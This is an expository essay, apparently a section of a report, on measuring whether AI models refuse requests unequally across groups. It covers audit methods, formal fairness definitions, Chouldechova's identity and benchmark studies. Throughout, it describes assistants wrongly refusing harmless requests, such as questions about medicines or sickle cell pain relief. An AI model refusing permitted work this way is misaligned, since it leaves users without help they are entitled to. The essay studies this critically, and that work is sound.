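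Control variables can also hide a real effect. If the developer controls for a danger score from its own filter, and the filter gives higher scores to requests written in dialect, the regression attributes the gap to danger. Omitting an important difference between the requests can make the regression show an effect that isn't real. Later logs also leave out users who gave up after a refusal. Regression is most useful for finding where a gap might be. The developer can then rewrite real requests from that area in the other dialect and send both versions.

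Developers usually don't know their users' race, and inferring it introduces errors. Suppose the true refusal rates are 6% for Black users and 2% for white users. If 70% of the users the developer labels Black are Black, and 90% of those it labels white are white, the measured rates are 4.8% and 2.4%, which shrinks the gap from 4 points to 2.4.

That calculation holds only if the labeling errors are unrelated to refusals. If the developer infers race from the same cue that triggers refusals, the audit can overstate the gap instead. In the earlier example, only a third of Black users write in the dialect, and the assistant refuses 10% of requests written in it and 2% of all others. The true gap between Black users and everyone else is about 2.7 points, but a developer that counts only dialect writers as Black would measure a gap of 8 points. Asking volunteers for their race avoids these errors,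 although volunteers may differ from other users.

Probes of a model's internal activations don't solve this problem, because they can falsely indicate that a user belongs to a group when the user only raises a topic stereotypically associated with it. Probes are more useful after a paired test has found a gap in refusals. The developer can then remove the dialect signal and check whether the gap closes.

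### Tests that an unfair system can pass

Zollo and colleagues ran four experiments in which a system looked fair in a standard test but behaved unfairly in other conditions. None of the experiments measured refusals, but a refusal audit could fail in the same way.

In the first experiment, five small models summarized 250 invented résumés, each under names typical of four racial groups. The standard score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, was almost equal across groups. Llama 2 7B scored highest, so an employer might have chosen it. But when another language model played a hiring manager and read Llama's summaries, it picked white candidates for interviews at a rate about 5% higher than the rate for Black or Hispanic candidates with identical résumés. The gap for Gemma 2 2B was under 2%. Llama's gap shrank when it summarized résumés without names, which suggests that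 most of the bias came from the summaries. A simulated manager is weak evidence about real hiring, and the gap amounts to at most about a dozen résumés. Still, the experiment shows how equal scores on a convenient measure can miss bias, and equal refusal rates can mislead in the same way.

The second experiment concerned red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Seven language models each wrote 1,000 hostile questions about women for four chatbots. Llama 3 8B gave offensive replies most readily across all the questions, but Llama looked like the fairest of the four on the questions that Mistral 7B wrote. A refusal audit that relies on one model to write its requests could go wrong in the same way. A company could also try several sets of requests and publish the most flattering results.

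In the third, the researchers asked hostile questions about gay people after zero, one, three or five exchanges about math or health. Gemma 2 2B looked worse than the larger Gemma 2 9B when the question came first, but better when it came later. Most refusal experiments also use a single message, so they could miss a similar reversal.

The fourth used Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator that lets users adjust how closely it follows familiar images. At a low setting, its pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women received similar scores for sexual content. At higher settings, the scores rose sharply for pictures of Latina women and barely changed for the others. A developer that tested only the low setting would have missed the difference.

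An assistant's refusals can depend on the deployer's instructions, the memory feature and any separate filter, as well as the model. An audit of the model alone could miss a difference in refusals that one of these creates, so the auditor should test the finished product and place the cue about who is asking at several points in a conversation. After release, whenever the developer changes the model, the instructions or the filter, it can draw a new random sample of real requests and resend each one with only that cue changed.

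## Whether equal refusal rates are a coherent goal

Researchers have precisely defined several kinds of equality, and an assistant usually cannot satisfy all of them at once. An assistant that refuses two groups equally often may still refuse one group's harmless questions more often. Another may refuse one group twice as often even though it treats identical questions the same way, because the groups ask different things. Measuring the gap between two groups' refusal rates therefore doesn't settle which kind of equality the assistant should aim for.

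### The formal definitions

Let $R=1$ when the assistant refuses and $H=1$ when the request is harmful. $A$ is the user's group and $X$ is the request. Each definition compares two groups, $a$ and $b$.

- Statistical parity means equal refusal rates, whatever the groups ask: $P(R=1\mid A=a)=P(R=1\mid A=b)$.
- Conditional parity means equal refusal rates among comparable requests. If $C(X)$ is the kind of request, then $P(R=1\mid C(X)=c,A=a)=P(R=1\mid C(X)=c,A=b)$ for every kind $c$.
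- Equal false refusal rates means that harmless requests face the same chance of refusal: $P(R=1\mid H=0,A=a)=P(R=1\mid H=0,A=b)$.
- Equal precision of refusals means that the same share of refused requests is harmful: $P(H=1\mid R=1,A=a)=P(H=1\mid R=1,A=b)$.
- Counterfactual invariance means that the decision stays the same when only the cue about the user changes.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write $X(z)$ for the text as it would have been if an irrelevant attribute had the value $z$. A model $f$ is invariant if $f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$ for any two values. Because an assistant's replies vary by chance, it makes more sense to compare probabilities of refusal:

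$$P(R=1\mid X(a))=P(R=1\mid X(b))$$

This has to hold for each request, whereas the other four definitions concern averages over many requests.

### Why the definitions conflict

The best-known dispute over such definitions concerned COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made the software, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When reoffending rates differ between groups, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both must make errors at different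 rates for each.

The same algebra applies to refusals. Let $p$ be the share of a group's requests that are harmful, FNR the share of harmful requests that the assistant answers, PPV the precision of its refusals, and FPR its false refusal rate. The assistant correctly refuses a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of all requests. For each correct refusal, it makes $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false ones. Dividing the false refusals by the share of requests that are harmless, $1-p$, gives Chouldechova's identity:

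$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same share of harmful requests caught, but different values of $p$, their false refusal rates must differ. Suppose each group sends 1,000 borderline requests, the assistant catches 80% of the harmful ones, and half of its refusals are correct.

| | First group | Second group |
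|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful requests refused | 80 | 160 |
| Harmless requests refused | 80 | 160 |
| Overall refusal rate | 16% | 32% |
| False refusal rate | 8.9% (80 of 900) | 20% (160 of 800) |

Refusals are equally precise for both groups, but a person in the second group with a harmless question is more than twice as likely to be refused. To lower the second group's false refusal rate to 8.9% while still catching 80% of its harmful requests, the assistant could wrongly refuse only 71 of the group's 800 harmless requests. Its refusals would then be 69% precise for the second group and 50% precise for the first. The assistant would also have to get better at telling the second group's harmful and harmless requests apart, which a developer can't achieve just by wanting to.

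Perfect accuracy would remove the conflict over errors but not the difference in overall refusal rates. An assistant that never made a mistake would still refuse 10% of the first group's requests and 20% of the second's.

If the developer sets both groups' total refusal rates to 24%, the assistant has to refuse 80 more requests from the first group and 80 fewer from the second. It does the least damage by changing its decisions on the closest calls. Suppose 10% of the requests it newly refuses are harmful, as are 30% of those it newly answers. The first group's false refusal rate then rises from 8.9% to 16.9%, while the second's falls from 20% to 13%. Across both groups, the assistant makes more mistakes of both kinds, refusing 256 harmless requests instead of 240 and answering 76 harmful ones instead of 60. The developer could also reach parity by refusing 32% of each group's requests, but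 that would help no one in the second group.

Filters that give each message a danger score have a similar problem. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the messages that score 0.3 are harmful, whichever group sent them. Let $x$ be the average score of harmless messages and $y$ the average score of harmful ones. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of harmful messages, so

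$$(1-p)x+py=p$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same for both groups but $p$ differs, this gives two different equations. Their only common solution is $x=0$ and $y=1$, which means the filter would have to be perfect. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves the result this way.

### One threshold can produce different averages

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that people have drawn too gloomy a conclusion from these theorems. They think the theorems mostly show that several flawed definitions of fairness are incompatible. They would estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone, so that people with similar risks are treated similarly.

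Applying the same threshold to two groups generally produces different average refusal rates. Suppose 60% of suspicious-looking requests and 1% of ordinary ones are harmful, and an assistant refuses every suspicious-looking request and no others, whoever asks. If 5% of one group's requests and 15% of another's look suspicious, the groups' refusal rates are also 5% and 15%. The assistant refuses 2.1% of the first group's harmless requests and 6.7% of the second's, even though both groups faced the same rule. Economists call this problem infra-marginality, because averages include many easy cases far from the margin, while discrimination happens at the margin.

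Corbett-Davies and Goel use COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, to show how requiring equal detention rates can do harm. They suppose that judges should detain defendants with at least a 25% chance of committing a violent crime. Equal detention rates would require a threshold of about 16% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (Corbett-Davies and Goel print these two figures the other way around, but their explanation that white defendants would face too strict a threshold makes sense only in this order.) Courts would then detain some low-risk white defendants and release some high-risk Black defendants. Since victims of violence often live near the offender, this could harm Black communities too.

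This argument is a good reason not to treat every difference in averages as proof of unfairness. It is less useful for defending a particular assistant, because it depends on the risk estimates being accurate. A developer who claims to apply one threshold to everyone has to show that the assistant doesn't overestimate the danger of requests in dialect.

### How refusals differ from loans and bail

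In a lending audit, everyone has asked for a loan. An assistant's users choose their own questions, so differences in overall refusal rates partly reflect what people ask. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this when they compare groups named in prompts. They take each group's refusal rates for harmless and toxic prompts, then calculate what its overall rate would be if every group had the same mix:

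$$P(R=1\mid H=0,A=a)\,P(H=0)+P(R=1\mid H=1,A=a)\,P(H=1)$$

The correction changed their estimates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. In the invented example above, 15% of all requests are harmful. Using that mix for both groups changes the refusal rates from 16% and 32% to 19.6% and 29%. The gap shrinks from 16 points to 9.4, and the remaining gap comes from the difference in false refusals. Khorramrouz and Levy did not need this correction because they sent the same templates about every group, so equal overall refusal rates would already have meant conditional parity.

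The correction depends on knowing which requests are harmful, and people disagree about that. COMPAS researchers could check whether police had arrested a defendant again. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that even this measure is biased, because police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor drug offenses. For refusals, the label for harm usually comes from a rater or another model. The two models that Al Hasan and Biswas used as judges largely agreed about false refusals but differed substantially about which replies to toxic prompts were harmful.

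Biased labels could create the difference in rates of harmful requests that makes the definitions conflict. Suppose that only 100 of the second group's 1,000 requests are harmful, the same as in the first group, but raters who misread dialect label another 100 as harmful. The assistant refuses 80 of the truly harmful requests, 80 of the mislabeled ones and 160 others. The developer's figures would match the table above, but the true precision of refusals for the second group would be 25% instead of 50%, and the true false refusal rate would be 26.7% instead of 20%. The developer might cite Chouldechova's identity to explain why the gap was unavoidable, even though its own raters' errors caused it.

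Users also change what they ask after a refusal. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and counts about 31% of user messages as new attempts at an earlier request. Most of these followed unsatisfactory answers of all kinds, so the figure is weak evidence about refusals. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes WildChat users who insisted after the model declined and others who changed their request. When a conversation stops, the transcript doesn't show whether the user was satisfied or gave up. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users escalate or leave when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word.

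These reactions can create a gap in refusal rates even when the assistant treats everyone alike. Suppose two groups of 100 people each ask one question per person, and the assistant refuses ten people in each group. In one group, those ten leave, so the refusal rate is 10%. In the other, they each try three more times and are refused each time, which makes 40 refusals out of 130 requests, or 31%. An auditor can avoid this by counting only first attempts.

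Users' reactions to refusals can also hide a gap in refusal rates. Suppose a tenth of dialect speakers' requests are about medicines, and the assistant refuses 20% of those and 1% of the rest. Their overall refusal rate is 2.9%. If refusals teach them to stop asking about medicines, the rate falls to 1%, and the assistant looks fairer because it has discouraged those requests. Counting only first attempts doesn't fix this, because these users no longer make one. The benchmark *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulates users who ask again and make their harmless purpose clearer, so it can't show how many real users never ask again.

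Finally, some cues should change the answer. An assistant asked what to take for back pain should answer a woman in late pregnancy differently from other users, since doctors advise against ibuprofen at that stage. A child who asks about fasting also needs different treatment from an adult. In both cases, though, the cue mostly calls for a different answer, and refusing outright may be worse than giving the standard answer.

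### The case for equal totals

Statistical parity is most useful for flagging possible problems. A developer can measure overall refusal rates without deciding which requests were harmful, so biased raters can't distort them. In the mislabeling example, the developer would see refusal rates of 16% and 32% no matter how the raters labeled the requests, and that gap might lead it to check the labels.

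Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, call unequal refusals a problem of "access fairness", because refusals determine who can get information or creative help. They propose that developers publish with each test a "fairness card" that lists refusal rates by group and the prompts, settings and scoring method.

Their own experiment shows how unreliable an alarm can be without those details. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B on prompts about Christian and Muslim men and women and measured how often its replies contained words associated with stereotypes. The rate was above 5% for all four groups when the model continued a story, and below 5% for all four when it wrote a personnel memo. An auditor with a 5% limit could have honestly reported either a pass or a failure, depending on the prompts used. The experiment measured stereotypes rather than refusals, but refusal rates also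 depend heavily on the prompts. Swisher's ceiling on mutual information would have the same weakness, because it depends on which requests an auditor counts.

Parity is harder to defend as a target. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where an institution may want, or the law may require, equal proportions from each group. She finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Refusals are more like those predictions, because nobody benefits simply from refusals being shared equally.

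Still, there is a serious argument for aiming at equal refusal rates. People with poor access to doctors may ask an assistant more medical questions, and so receive more refusals. This would count as fair under a measure that compares only similar requests, even though it adds to the disadvantage these people already have. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept a similar argument in lending, where different standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

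An assistant would do better to refuse fewer medical questions from everyone. That would help people with no doctor without making the assistant stricter toward anyone else. In the United States, adjusting refusals by race to balance the totals would also invite the equal-protection objection. Equal refusal rates make sense as a target mainly when every group asks the same harmless questions, as they might on a bank's mortgage page. The right refusal rate is then close to zero for everyone.

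### The case for comparing similar requests

Conditional parity avoids blaming an assistant for differences in what people ask. It also resembles the comparison with qualified candidates that the Court required in *Wards Cove*. Chouldechova notes that an analyst can apply any of the group definitions conditionally, so an analyst could also compare false refusal rates within each topic.

Whether refusal rates are equal depends on which requests count as comparable. If they have to use the same words, a request in dialect is never comparable with one in standard English. If they only have to share a topic, a question about a medicine's usual dose could count as comparable with one about its fatal dose. A group that asked about fatal doses more often would then be refused more often and would seem to face discrimination.

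Broad categories can also conceal discrimination. Suppose an assistant refuses every question about pain relief for sickle cell disease, which in the United States mostly affects Black people. The refusal rate within the topic is 100% for all groups, so the assistant satisfies conditional parity. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe an equivalent case in lending, where a bank that judges applicants only by zip code, ignoring income and credit history, can have calibrated scores while rejecting creditworthy Black applicants. Comparing overall refusal rates might reveal the sickle cell problem. The developer would then have to justify refusing the whole topic, as an employer has to justify a diploma requirement.

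### The case for ignoring irrelevant cues

Counterfactual invariance most closely matches the complaint of the woman in the sedative case. One can test that complaint without knowing how many dialect speakers use the assistant, what else they ask or which of their requests are harmful.

The simple case for answering users the same way whatever their names, according to Eloundou and colleagues, is that a name doesn't reliably indicate anyone's demographic group. They also acknowledge that a user might get more useful answers if the assistant took account of who she probably is. This argument for personalization has more force for restaurant recommendations than for refusals, because a refusal based on a wrong guess leaves the user with no answer.

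Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance sometimes implies equality between groups, and the kind of equality depends on how the data arose. If a person's harmful intent shapes the words she types, an invariant model refuses harmless requests at the same rate for each group, and does the same for harmful requests. If instead the words determine whether a rater labels the request harmful, an invariant model can satisfy statistical parity. They suggest that this result could help people choose between definitions of fairness, but leave open whether choosing that way would be ethically sound.

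The theorem is less useful for assistants than it seems because it assumes that, once harmfulness is accounted for, the user's group is unrelated to the parts of the request that the cue leaves unchanged. But groups differ in which topics they raise, whatever their intentions. An assistant that refuses all sickle cell questions responds the same way in every dialect, yet it refuses a larger share of Black users' requests, both among harmless requests and overall.

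Changing only the writing style of a request is enough to test whether an assistant penalizes dialect. Someone trying to save the theorem could treat the topic as part of the cue too, and consider what the woman would have asked, and whether she would have received an answer, if she had belonged to another group. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a realistic comparison would change more than writing style. The paper is right about what a full causal account requires, but no auditor can work out what someone would have asked if they had lived a different life.

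Veitch and colleagues also stress that people have to judge whether a cue is irrelevant, and that the answer depends on the use. A paired-prompt test can show that an assistant reacts to a mention of pregnancy, but not whether it should. For some tasks, nobody would dispute that a cue is irrelevant. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, for instance, asked models whether one sentence followed from another, which has nothing to do with the reader's religion.

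### The case for recognizing relevant differences

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have come to treat any difference between groups as bias. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. But a fair answer sometimes requires noticing those differences. A synagogue may prefer a Jewish candidate for a post that shapes its policies, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

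They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. In half of each set, the right answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. Let $c$ be the number of correct answers among the 1,000 questions in a set that call for a difference. Let $w$ be the number of times the model singles out a group in the other 1,000. The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{c}{1000},\qquad \text{CtxtAware}=\frac{c}{c+w}$$

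A model that treats everyone alike scores 0 on DiffAware. A model that singles out a group in every question, and always picks the right group when a difference is warranted, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o looked almost perfectly fair on two older benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling three large models to avoid bias usually lowered their DiffAware scores. Some models reversed correct factual answers, such as which sex is overrepresented in an occupation. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware scores but lowered CtxtAware scores. By analogy, a developer that trains an assistant to ignore every personal detail might close the dialect gap but also make the assistant ignore a pregnancy.

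In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful explanation. They suspect that models can often recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is an easier answer. Their method makes a model decide whether the situation calls for different treatment before it answers. Across ten models and the four sets of questions about values, the method achieved the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations.

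DiffAware, however, counts only the questions in which a difference is warranted, so a method that encouraged models to draw distinctions everywhere would also score well. Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting a model's first decision did not always improve its final answer. Some of the answers the benchmark counts as correct are political. For example, many people would reject its answer to whether there should be an effort to recruit more Black Americans as college teachers. Wang and colleagues accept that users with other values may prefer other tests.

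These experiments are little help in understanding refusals, because Wang and colleagues found that models rarely refused the benchmark's questions and dropped those refusals before scoring. The benchmark also leaves out medical reasons for treating groups differently, which matter most for an assistant. But the two-step method suits refusals well. If a user mentions that she is pregnant, the assistant can first consider whether pregnancy changes the danger of her request, as it does for a question about ibuprofen but not for one about a spreadsheet formula. Before relying on such a difference, a developer needs the same evidence as for any other use of a personal attribute.

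### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair at all

Anthis and colleagues make the most pessimistic argument, that no general-purpose language model can satisfy any of the standard technical definitions of fairness, even with much better data and measurement.

One reason is that these definitions require a specified population. The developer of a bail tool that serves one county can measure error rates among the people who appear in court there, but an assistant serves people in many countries who ask about almost everything. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population it might serve. The number of groups also doubles with each yes-or-no trait, so ten traits produce 1,024 groups, and testing each one on 50 topics would require measuring 51,200 refusal rates.

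Another reason is that different tasks need different information. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to know a patient's. Removing this information from the model to protect the borrower would endanger the patient. Anthis and colleagues doubt that developers can yet change how a model uses an attribute in one task without affecting other tasks.

Two systems that each satisfy statistical parity can also violate it when a developer combines them. Suppose a model refuses 5% of each group's requests and a separate filter blocks 5% of each group's requests. If both reject the same requests from one group but entirely different requests from the other, the combined product refuses 5% of the first group's requests and 10% of the second's.

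These are good reasons to distrust any company that calls its assistant fair without qualification, but weaker reasons to give up on equal refusal rates. A refusal is much closer to a yes-or-no decision than most of what an assistant writes, so the definitions of fairness fit refusals better than they fit essays or stories. A developer can also make a narrow claim that is still useful. It might show that, in one product, writing in African American English raises the refusal rate for questions about medicines by less than half a percentage point. That would answer the woman's complaint, though it would not prove the model fair in general.

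Anthis and colleagues would probably agree, since they recommend evaluations for specific contexts. They acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically, that new definitions might avoid the problem, and that nobody has measured how far a real system could satisfy the existing ones. Vladimirova and colleagues instead think fairness problems persist largely because researchers test models in ways that can't be compared. Better reporting would make those tests easier to compare, but it would not remove the conflict in Chouldechova's identity.

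### Matching the goal to the cue

No single definition suits every cue. The choice depends mainly on whether the cue changes how dangerous an answer would be.

| Cue | Suitable goal |
|---|---|
| Dialect, name or stated race | Counterfactual invariance, unless the cue changes the medical or factual answer |
| Topic that one group raises more | Conditional parity within the topic, plus a justification for refusing the topic so often |
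| Age, pregnancy or disclosed illness | Different treatment when the cue changes the danger, and invariance otherwise |
| Profession | Conditional parity among users with equally good evidence of their credentials |
| Country or nationality | Invariance, apart from restrictions that the law requires |

Equal false refusal rates are a useful check when experts can agree on which requests are harmless. A gap between groups is a reason to look at the individual requests, since using the same threshold for both groups can produce a gap without any unfairness. Equal precision is a weaker check because it measures how often refusals are correct, which matters to the developer, while a user with a harmless question cares about her chance of getting an answer. In the worked example, refusals were equally precise for both groups, but harmless requests from one group were refused more than twice as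 often as those from the other.

A request often contains several cues about who is asking. If a 15-year-old asks in African American English how to fast for a week, the assistant should take her age into account and ignore her dialect. The right comparison is with a 15-year-old who asks the same thing in standard English. Comparing her with adults, or with the average dialect speaker, would mix the effect of age, which should matter, with the effect of dialect, which shouldn't.
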